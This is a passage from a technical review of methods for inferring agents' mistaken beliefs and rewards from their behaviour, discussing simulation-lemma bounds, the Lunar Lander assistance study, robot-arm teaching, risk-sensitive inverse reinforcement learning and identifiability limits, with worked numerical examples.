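An agent that plans perfectly under its own beliefs loses at most twice this bound compared with the best policy. This is because the policy it chooses must look at least as good to it as the best policy, and it may overvalue the first and undervalue the second by up to the bound each.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the most an agent can earn is 10. If its beliefs misplace 1% of the probability, it can lose at most 1.8. If they misplace 10%, the bound rises to 18, which is more than the agent could earn. The bound gets this large because the usual proof counts another 10% as misplaced at every step, and the total soon exceeds 100%.

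Lobel and Parr instead track how much the expected and real distributions over states still overlap after each step. Their bound on the difference in value is the best possible for a fixed policy, and doubling it gives a limit on the agent's loss of

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma+\gamma\varepsilon)}$$

This bound is 1.65 when the beliefs misplace 1% of the probability and 9.5 when they misplace 10%. It also exceeds 10 when they misplace more than about 11%. If a driving program gives hard braking a 70% chance of working and the real chance is 30%, it misplaces 40% of the probability, so neither bound limits its losses. The bounds are informative when the errors are small, but the beliefs that observers most want to find often have large errors.

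The bounds also describe the worst case, and a large error in the agent's beliefs may not reduce its reward. Suppose an agent always takes the option it thinks is better, and must choose between a certain reward of 4 and a gamble that gives 10 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If it believes the gamble succeeds half the time and the real chance is 90%, it gambles, which is the right choice. If it believes the chance is 45% and the real chance is 35%, it gambles and gets 0.5 less on average than the certain reward, which it would have chosen if it had known the real chance.

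An error can also be harmless because it leaves values unchanged. A commuter who confuses two equally fast roads to work loses no time. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys methods that exploit this by training models to give accurate values without requiring them to match the environment in other respects.

Errors about places the agent never visits are harder to classify. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that weights each error by how often the model predicts the policy would visit that state and take that action. Errors elsewhere don't affect the policy's reward, but they may be the reason the agent chose that policy. For example, a commuter who wrongly believes that a short cut is always blocked will never take it. Their expectations about every road they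 use may be accurate, so nothing surprises them, but they lose ten minutes a day.

An agent's success is therefore weak evidence that its beliefs are right. Wrong beliefs are also weak evidence that an agent will choose badly. In the household survey, correcting the estimated beliefs barely changed the predicted choices.

### Weak and strong tests of a recovered model

A recovered model's fit to the actions used to estimate it is weak evidence that the model is correct, since many beliefs can fit the same choices. A good fit may also be a poor guide to how useful the model is. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a similar problem for artificial agents that plan with a learned model, where a model that assigns a higher likelihood to the data does not necessarily lead to more reward.

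Predicting actions that the observer did not use to fit the model is a somewhat better test, because a model that has only fitted noise will fail it. The models of the monkeys' beliefs passed such a test by explaining about 65% of the cursor's errors in new trials. But if the tasks leave part of the belief undetermined, a wrong model can predict new actions in the same tasks just as well as the right one.

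New tasks can show that such a model is wrong. In the earlier gamble with three possible endings, suppose the observer has seen only the task in which A is worth 10, and has inferred that the agent gives A a probability of 0.5. Two models fit the observed choices equally well: in the first, the agent gives the remaining 0.5 to B, and in the second, to C. Now suppose that B is worth 10 instead of A, and that B's real probability is 0.5, so the agent ought to gamble. The first model predicts that the agent will wrongly play safe 27% of the time, and the second predicts 98%.

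In a simulation, Reddy and colleagues used recovered beliefs to infer unknown goals in new tasks. They first inferred what the user with scrambled keys believed each key did, and then inferred the user's rewards from other demonstrations. The inferred rewards were accurate when they used the recovered beliefs, but not when they assumed that the user knew what the keys did. As in the other simulations, the user met all of the method's assumptions.

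A more direct test is to ask the agent what will happen next. A mistaken driver who has just braked will expect the car to be almost stationary in two seconds, while a late driver who understands the ice will expect it to still be sliding. The answer doesn't depend on the observer's model of how the driver plans. The spaceship experiment by Rafferty and colleagues came close to this test by comparing the inferred beliefs with participants' reports. A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match, because people may act on expectations they can't put into words.

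The strongest test is to correct the supposed belief and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted. If someone convinces the mistaken driver that the car slows at only 2 m/s², the driver should start braking 37.5 metres earlier at 15 m/s and 16.7 metres earlier at 10 m/s. The late driver already knew this and should change nothing. The test should check the size of the change, because any warning about ice might make a driver more cautious.

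The algebra study by Rafferty and colleagues also tried to correct people's beliefs, but it was a less precise test. People who practised a skill that the model rated below 0.85 improved more than those who practised one they had supposedly mastered. But the researchers had not assigned people to these groups at random, and weaker students may have had more room to improve. The researchers also compared total scores, whereas a sharper test would check whether people who practised moving terms stopped making sign errors but kept making other mistakes at the same rate.

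### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues tested their method on people playing the video game Lunar Lander. The player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags without crashing or flying off the screen. The flags could be in any of nine places, which gave nine tasks with the same physics.

The researchers recruited 12 people, with an average age of 24. After 9 to 18 practice attempts, each person played 45 times with assistance and 45 times without. The researchers varied which condition came first so that practice would not favour either.

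The method needs a set of possible beliefs to search. The game's physics depends on seven settings, including engine power and game speed, but the researchers had no formula for the physics and could only run the game's code forwards. They therefore drew 100 random combinations of settings and estimated a probability for each. In effect, the search became a choice from a list, though one drawn at random rather than from a catalogue of known mistakes.

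Game speed mattered much more than the other six settings. The researchers then varied speed while keeping the others at their real values, and found that a slower game than the real one best explained the players' actions. This matched how people played, since they seemed to underestimate gravity and often hit the ground.

The assistance used the recovered physics to work out what the player was trying to do. When a player in state $s_t$ pressed a key $a^h_t$, the software predicted the next state the player expected, and then took the real action whose result was most similar:

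$$a_t=\arg\min_a D_{\text{KL}}\big(T(\cdot\mid s_t,a^h_t)\,\big\|\,T^{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s_t,a)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Reddy and colleagues call this internal-to-real dynamics transfer. The software doesn't need the player's intended landing spot as an input, because it is only meant to produce the next state that the player expects. In simulation, it also helped the user who ignored inertia move directly to the target.

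Similar software in the driver's car would press the brake three times as hard as the driver did, because the driver expects three times the real deceleration. If the driver pressed gently and expected 1 m/s², the car would slow at 1 m/s². But the software cannot carry out a plan that the real dynamics make impossible. If the driver expected 6 m/s², the car would slow at only the 2 m/s² the ice allows and would still slide 37.5 metres past the line.

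With assistance, the players landed successfully more often and crashed less often, and both differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001). They also rated the game differently on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
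| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for "My actions were carried out". Even with assistance, players tended to disagree that they had avoided crashing.

### Did the players believe in slower physics?

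The last two ratings support the idea that the players had mistaken expectations. Without assistance, they felt that the game responded to their keys but did not do what they intended. They also tended to agree that they understood the physics even though they crashed a lot, which is what one would expect if they didn't know their beliefs were wrong.

But slow reactions could produce the same estimate. A player who understands gravity but fires the engine half a second late will act much like someone who expects the spacecraft to fall more slowly. The final search varied only game speed, so the players' lateness could only appear in the estimate as a belief about speed. A referee of the paper by Reddy and colleagues asked whether the simulated grid users might likewise know the dynamics but be unable to choose the right actions in time. That question applies better to people playing a fast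 game.

As a check, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's unassisted attempts. In each case they found the same physics as in the model used to assist that person, which they had fitted to the earlier participants. This result would be expected if the players all held the same false belief, but also if they all had ordinary human reaction times.

Running the game at several speeds could distinguish these explanations. If players assume the game runs at a particular slower speed, they should do best at that speed and fire the engine too early at even slower speeds. If they just react late, slowing the game should reduce their errors but not make them fire too early.

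Reddy and colleagues take the success of the assistance as grounds for confidence in the recovered beliefs, but it does not settle whether those beliefs are accurate, because the assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%. A slower spacecraft gives any player more time to think, whatever they believe about gravity. With assistance, players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which Reddy and colleagues credit with helping them to stabilise the flight. They compared the assistance only with no assistance. A better comparison would have been software that slowed the spacecraft by 30% without using the recovered beliefs, or that used a deliberately wrong model of the players' beliefs.

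The study also did not test the model on a new kind of task. Another referee suggested asking players to hover, which could help identify their belief more precisely. If a slower game weakens gravity and the engines equally, players who expect everything in slow motion should still fire the main engine for the right proportion of the time. Players who underestimate only gravity should fire it too little and sink.

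### Teaching people the real dynamics

The assistance in Lunar Lander made the game behave more as players expected, without trying to change their beliefs. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) instead tried to make people's beliefs more accurate, which is closer to the strongest test. Participants moved a robot arm around four targets on a table by pointing a finger at a webcam. Software made the arm drift in one direction, and participants had to learn to compensate.

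To teach people efficiently, the robot needed to predict how their beliefs would change. The researchers recorded 12 people learning to control the arm without help, and fitted a neural network that updated its estimate of each person's internal model after each movement. As in the other methods, they assumed that people's actions were approximately optimal given their current beliefs. They treated the arm's dynamics as linear and the penalty for errors as quadratic, which gave them a formula for the best action under any belief. Otherwise, they would have had to solve a new planning problem every time the belief changed.

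The robot then chose movements that would bring a person's estimated belief closer to the real dynamics while interfering as little as possible. The arm carried out the average of the person's command and the robot's. At first, the robot exaggerated the drift, which made the movement worse but the drift easier to notice.

Ten other people each tried one drifting arm with teaching and another without, in random order. With teaching, their commands were significantly closer to the best ones (p = 0.001). This is better evidence about beliefs than the success of the Lunar Lander assistance, because the researchers measured the person's own commands rather than the movements after the robot had altered those commands.

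But the participants did not report understanding the robot better or finding it easier to control. Tian and colleagues suggest that the sessions of only a few minutes may have been too short for people to notice a difference. The Lunar Lander players did feel that they understood the physics better when the software was compensating for their mistakes, although nobody had taught them anything. People's sense of understanding seems to depend partly on whether things happen as they expect, so asking them to predict a particular movement is a better test of what they understand.

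Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure people's internal models directly and instead used the quality of people's commands as a proxy. Those commands also came from sessions in which the robot could still intervene, so some of the improvement may have been a reaction to the exaggerated drift. A stronger test would have been to switch the teaching off, ask people to move the arm to new targets, and check whether they compensated for the drift by the amount their estimated beliefs implied.

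## When the reward, the planner or stable beliefs are wrongly assumed

An observer who is slightly wrong about the agent's goal can usually still find a belief that fits the agent's choices, but it won't be the belief the agent holds. Suppose the agent in the earlier gamble has to walk across town to play, and dislikes the walk as much as losing a payment of 1. It thinks the gamble pays 10 with probability 0.6, so playing is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to it. With a safe payment of 4 and a temperature of 1, it gambles 73.1% of the time. An observer who doesn't know about the walk solves $10p-4=1$ and concludes that the agent believes the probability is 0.5, mistaking its dislike of the walk for pessimism about the gamble.

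Changing the prize would expose the mistake, but changing the safe payment would not, because the observer would still infer $p=0.5$. If the prize is 20 and the safe payment 10, the agent values the gamble at 11 and again plays 73.1% of the time, but the observer now infers $p=0.55$. The odds haven't changed, so one of the observer's assumptions must be wrong. An observer who suspects a fixed cost $c$ can solve $10p-c=5$ and $20p-c=11$, which gives the true belief of 0.6 and a cost of 1.

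### Risk aversion looks like pessimism

A driver who stays far behind the car in front may think it is likely to brake suddenly, or may just be very afraid of a crash. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extends earlier work by Majumdar and colleagues on such drivers. The paper models people as judging an uncertain cost $Z$ by a coherent risk measure $\rho$, a rule that turns the cost into a single number and meets four conditions. A cost that is never lower than another must not get a lower number, adding a fixed amount to a cost must raise its number by that amount, doubling a cost must double its number, and the number for two costs combined must not exceed the sum of their separate numbers.

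According to a theorem from 1999 by Artzner and colleagues, every such rule has the form

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

where $\mathcal{Q}$ is a set of distorted versions of the original probabilities. The person acts like someone who ignores risk but expects the worst distribution in the set.

For example, suppose an agent judges a gamble by the average of its worst 80% of outcomes, a standard measure called conditional value-at-risk. If the gamble pays 10 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, the 40% of outcomes that pay nothing make up half of the worst 80%. The agent therefore values the gamble at 5, as would a risk-neutral agent who believed the probability of winning was 0.5.

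The two agents differ when the prize goes to the other outcome, because the worst distribution depends on which outcome is bad. The table shows how four agents would value the gamble under different prizes. All four value the original at 5.

| Agent | 10 for success | 20 for success | 10 for failure | 10 either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes success has probability 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
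| Believes 0.6, dislikes the walk | 5 | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Believes 0.6, averages the worst 80% | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 |
| Believes 0.67, values this gamble's prizes 25% less | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

An observer who assumed that the third agent was risk-neutral would infer probabilities of 0.5 for success and 0.25 for failure, which don't sum to one. People show a similar pattern in the Ellsberg paradox, which Singh and colleagues use to motivate their model. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black wins, and no single belief about the second urn explains both choices.

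In a driving simulator, Singh and colleagues asked ten people to follow an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. Using about a minute of driving per person, their method reproduced driving styles from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. It predicted the driving better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible. But the experiment doesn't separate caution due to dislike of risk from caution due to beliefs about the other car. Singh and colleagues assume that drivers know what the car in front might do but not how likely each manoeuvre is, and they interpret the set $\mathcal{Q}$ partly as uncertainty about those probabilities.

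### Every goal fits every behaviour

The tests in the table only distinguish explanations that the observer has already thought of. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that there are always others. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations, including false beliefs. Even an observer who knows the policy and the environment perfectly can't rule out any reward, because one possible planner ignores rewards and always returns the observed policy.

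Three such explanations would fit the driver who slides over the white line. The driver may want nothing and brake by reflex, may enjoy making exactly those pedal movements and never think ahead, or may hate making them and always choose the action they hate most.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out these absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any pair that reproduces the policy must be at least about as complex as the policy. The absurd pairs are barely more complex, since they add only a short instruction such as "take the action with the highest immediate reward". A realistic account of human biases needs a longer program. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek the worst outcome also adds almost no length, so preferring simplicity doesn't distinguish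 what someone wants from its opposite. The argument depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call some of their results semi-formal for this reason.

In practice, the loss could be large. They apply an earlier theorem to a helper that doesn't know the person's reward. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is some possible reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could lose under any reward. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily solve the problem, although it helps to infer the rewards of agents that plan perfectly.

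Even when the reward is known, an agent's choices depend on both its beliefs and its rule for acting on them, and different combinations of the two can produce the same choices. An agent might believe that a gamble succeeds with probability 0.3 but always act as though the probability were 0.5. No set of choices could distinguish it from an agent that believes the probability is 0.5 and acts on that belief.

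### What each method assumes about planning

Every method that holds the reward fixed therefore needs an assumption about how the agent turns beliefs into actions. Some of these assumptions are easier to test than others.

| Method | Assumption added to the known goal | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse soft Q-learning (Reddy and colleagues) | Soft-optimal choices under one belief that all tasks share | Predict choices in a known task left out of the fit |
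| List of misconceptions (Rafferty and colleagues) | Noisy planning, with the true belief on the list | Ask students what they believe, or compare with a model that contains no beliefs |
| Internal model estimation (Golub and colleagues) | The monkey aims straight at the target from where it thinks the cursor is | Only partly testable, because nobody can observe the intended direction |
| Questions to a trained agent (Richens and colleagues) | The agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model | Hard to test, because success in the world is a different thing |

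The deadline method of An and colleagues doesn't require a known reward, but it assumes that people plan soft-optimally, that their preferences stay the same as they age, and that the observer knows at least one of their beliefs. With more years of data than the method needs, the observer could test whether one set of preferences and beliefs fits every year. Checking the belief assumed to be known would require a survey of what people expect.

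A failed test shows that something is wrong, but an assumption can pass and still be false. The agent that believes the probability is 0.3 but acts as though it were 0.5 would pass every test based on its choices.

### Estimating the reward and the beliefs together

When the reward is also unknown, even a correct model of planning may not be enough. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can fit any policy perfectly by setting the reward to the logarithm of the choice probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the soft value of every state is then

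$$V(s)=\log\sum_a \exp\big(\log\pi(a\mid s)\big)=\log 1=0$$

A reward of zero in every state fits the agent's choices under any belief about the dynamics, because it makes no difference where the agent thinks its actions lead. The choices therefore contain no information about beliefs unless the observer restricts the reward. Methods that estimate both the reward and the beliefs have to restrict the reward, the beliefs or the relationship between the beliefs and the real dynamics.

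Herman and colleagues give the agent's beliefs and the real dynamics separate parameters in their equations, but set them equal in their experiments. They simulated an agent crossing a grid drawn over a satellite image, where a move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. The reward had only two unknown weights, one for terrain brightness, which favoured roads, and one for reaching the goal. Their method estimated both weights together with 45 transition parameters.

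The method needed far fewer demonstrations than one that first estimated the dynamics from observed transitions and then held them fixed. It also recovered more accurate dynamics, because the agent's choice of route was evidence about how hard the forest was to cross. The advantage carried over to a second map. But the simulated agent knew the real dynamics, so the experiment shows that actions can help estimate a correct model but doesn't show whether the method can recover a mistaken one.

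Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated a mistaken agent that moved between two boxes. Food appeared and disappeared in the boxes at random, and coloured lights gave unreliable hints about whether a box was full. The agent understood how the task worked but had the wrong numbers for it. For example, it thought food appeared in the first box with probability 0.20 per step, when the real probability was 0.15. The observer also had to estimate what the agent disliked, including a penalty of 0.3 for pressing the button that opened a box, compared with a reward of 1 for food.

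After 5,000 steps, the estimates were close but not exact. The fitted agent expected food to appear more often and disappear less often than the simulated agent did, which would have made it open the boxes more often, but a higher estimated cost of pressing the button offset this. As a result, the two agents chose actions with similar frequencies and waited about as long between presses. Wu and colleagues take this similarity as support for their method and expect more data to reduce the errors. The similarity also shows how well an error in the estimated cost can hide errors in the estimated beliefs.

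*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* extends the approach to an agent that steers towards a briefly visible "firefly" in a virtual landscape. In the foraging task, the observer saw the same coloured lights as the agent. Here the agent's observations are noisy and hidden from the observer, so the method averages over many simulated versions of what the agent may have seen. With 500 attempts of 5 to 15 steps each, it recovered a simulated agent's parameters closely. Both versions of the method assume that the observer knows the structure of the task and that the agent plans rationally given its own parameters. The simulated agent met these conditions, so the result doesn't show how the method would perform on animals that don't meet them.

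Wei and colleagues don't restrict the beliefs to a few numbers, but use the extra term mentioned earlier, which favours beliefs that fit the recorded transitions. They maximise the average over the data of

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\log T(s'\mid s,a)$$

The weight $\lambda$ expresses how accurate the observer assumes the expert's model is. The paper introduces it because an agent that expects a high reward can behave like one that is too optimistic about the dynamics. According to the paper, the extra term reduces this ambiguity "to some extent".

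On their 5 by 5 grid, all the reward was in one corner. They expressed the estimated reward as a probability for each square, so a perfect estimate would give that corner 1.00. With a $\lambda$ of 0.001, the corner got 0.21, and squares far from it also got high rewards. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the corner got 0.43, and most of the rest went to nearby squares. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 made little further difference. In tests with simulated robots, one or the other of their two algorithms did best in six of nine settings.

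Even a small $\lambda$ can determine which belief is inferred. Suppose an observer knows neither the value $r$ that an agent places on a gamble's prize nor the probability $p$ that the agent assigns to winning, and infers from the choices only that $rp=5$. Every pair with this product fits the choices equally well, so if the gamble has succeeded in 30% of the recorded attempts, any positive $\lambda$ makes the observer infer that $p=0.3$ and the prize is worth 16.7 to the agent. The observer would infer the same values for an agent that values the prize at 10 and wrongly believes the probability is 0.5, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

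A large $\lambda$ causes a different problem in situations that the recordings don't cover. There, the method of Wei and colleagues trains the dynamics to be as bad as possible for the policy it is learning. This makes the policy cautious, which is useful for a robot, but the resulting dynamics are not evidence of what the expert believed about those situations.

### How a false belief ends up in the inferred reward

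Most inverse reinforcement learning avoids joint estimation by assuming that the agent's beliefs are correct. Suppose an observer makes this assumption but has somehow worked out the agent's Q-values and state values correctly. Subtracting the discounted future value under the real dynamics then gives an estimated reward of

$$\hat R(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T(s'\mid s,a)-T^{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a)\big]V(s')$$

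The inferred reward now accounts for the whole effect of the false belief. For example, suppose the prize of 10 arrives one step after the gamble, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent believes the probability of winning is 0.5 when it is really 0.3. The observer would conclude that the agent gets an extra reward of 1.8 from gambling itself.

This reward fits the agent's choices perfectly until its beliefs change. With a safe payment of 4, the agent gambles 62% of the time. If someone tells it the real odds, it will gamble 21% of the time, but the observer will still predict 62%. Rawat and Rust similarly warn that different rewards can explain the same behaviour under one set of transition probabilities but imply different behaviour under another.

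The observer's own model of the world can also be wrong. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that infers a reward from people's choices between pairs of recorded episodes. The learner can't see the true state of the world, so it estimates the state with a learned model that contains errors.

They prove that the error in the inferred reward has a part that shrinks as people make more comparisons and a part that comes from the wrong model, which more comparisons don't remove. If the hidden state's dependence on its past fades quickly enough, the average error in the estimated state stays below $1/(1-\alpha)$ times a bound on the error that each step adds, where $\alpha < 1$ depends on the environment. For an $\alpha$ of 0.9, the limit is ten times the one-step bound. Zolnouri and Cayci don't consider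 people who are themselves mistaken about the dynamics, so a full account would have to add the distortion in the equation above.

### Learning the beliefs first

An observer who can set some tasks with known rewards can use them to infer the agent's beliefs, then use those beliefs to infer the unknown rewards in other tasks, as Reddy and colleagues did for the simulated user with scrambled keys. In the gamble, the observer might learn from a known prize of 10 that the agent believes the probability of winning is 0.5. If the prize is then a holiday of unknown worth and the agent values the gamble at 8, the holiday must be worth 16 to it. An observer who assumed that the agent knew the real probability of 0.3 would calculate 26.7.

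The standard method failed in that simulation because it assumed that the user knew what the keys did. When a user presses "left" to go down, the recorded move is to the left, so the method infers that the user wants something on the left. Reddy and colleagues scored each method by computing the best policy for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the true reward that policy collected.

A version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues link this result to the impossibility theorem. However, the two-stage method had an advantage because its first stage uses known rewards, which a joint method is designed to do without. The result is good evidence for collecting tasks with known rewards when possible, but weaker evidence about which method to use when no task's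 reward is known.

Mistakes in the first stage also carry over to the second. If the agent really believes in a probability of 0.6 but dislikes the walk across town, the holiday is worth 15 to it, not 16. The error is small here because the walk affects both tasks, so its effects partly cancel out. The error would be larger if the agent could play for the holiday from home. It would then value that gamble at 9, and the observer would infer that the holiday was worth 18.

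### Agents that know more than they use

Someone can know the real dynamics and still plan with simpler ones. Reddy and colleagues mention this as an alternative explanation of their results, since people may lack the mental resources to plan with everything they know. Suppose a commuter knows that the bus is late 10% of the time in dry weather and 50% of the time in the rain, and that it rains on a quarter of days. To save effort, the commuter plans every journey with the average, 20%. An observer would infer that the commuter is too pessimistic about the bus on dry days and too optimistic on wet ones, even though the commuter knows the right figures for both.

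The inferred model is still useful for predicting when the commuter will be late. But telling the commuter how often the bus is late in the rain would change nothing, because the commuter already knows. The commuter might plan more carefully for a more important appointment. If the agent gets no new information, but the inferred belief moves towards the real dynamics when the stakes rise or the agent has more time to think, the agent was probably simplifying. A change in stakes can also reveal a drawback that the observer left out of the reward, as with the walk across town, so varying the time to think is the cleaner test.

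Short-sighted planning can produce even larger errors. An agent that looks only five steps ahead will ignore a prize six steps away, and an observer who assumes it looks further may conclude that the agent thinks the prize is out of reach. Moving the prize one step closer would change the agent's behaviour abruptly. The change would be gradual if the agent were instead avoiding the prize because it believed each step might fail.

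### Beliefs that change during the recording

These examples all treat the agent's belief as fixed. Suppose the agent starts out believing that the gamble succeeds with probability 0.7, and lowers this steadily to 0.3 over 100 choices. With a safe payment of 4 and a temperature of 1, it would gamble in about 68% of the choices. A method that assumes a fixed belief would estimate that belief at about 0.48, which the agent held only briefly, around the middle of the recording.

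Splitting the data would reveal the change: the first 50 choices would give an estimate of about 0.59 and the last 50 about 0.40, a difference of nearly four standard errors. Golub and colleagues similarly refitted their model to the monkey's latest 48 trials. Shorter windows follow the belief more closely but make each estimate noisier.

The alternative is to model the learning itself. Tian and colleagues did this by fitting a neural network to predict how people's beliefs about a robot arm would change. The observer must then estimate both the initial belief and a rule for updating it. This replaces the assumption that beliefs are fixed with an assumption about how people learn, and a wrong learning rule can also distort the estimates.

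An agent that is still learning may also play partly to find out how often the gamble succeeds. If it values that information at 1, an observer who ignores that value will overestimate the agent's believed chance of success by 0.1. This is the opposite of the effect of the walk across town. The error should shrink as the agent becomes more certain, so the agent may seem to grow less optimistic even if its estimate of the odds never changed.

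The players' ratings in the Lunar Lander study give some support to the assumption of fixed beliefs. The researchers estimated beliefs only from games played without assistance, and players tended to disagree that they had improved over time in those games. Their average rating was 3.08 out of 7, compared with 5.83 with assistance. But players can revise their expectations about gravity without landing any better, and their ratings of improvement would not reflect that. Fitting the model separately to the first and last unassisted games would have been a more direct check.
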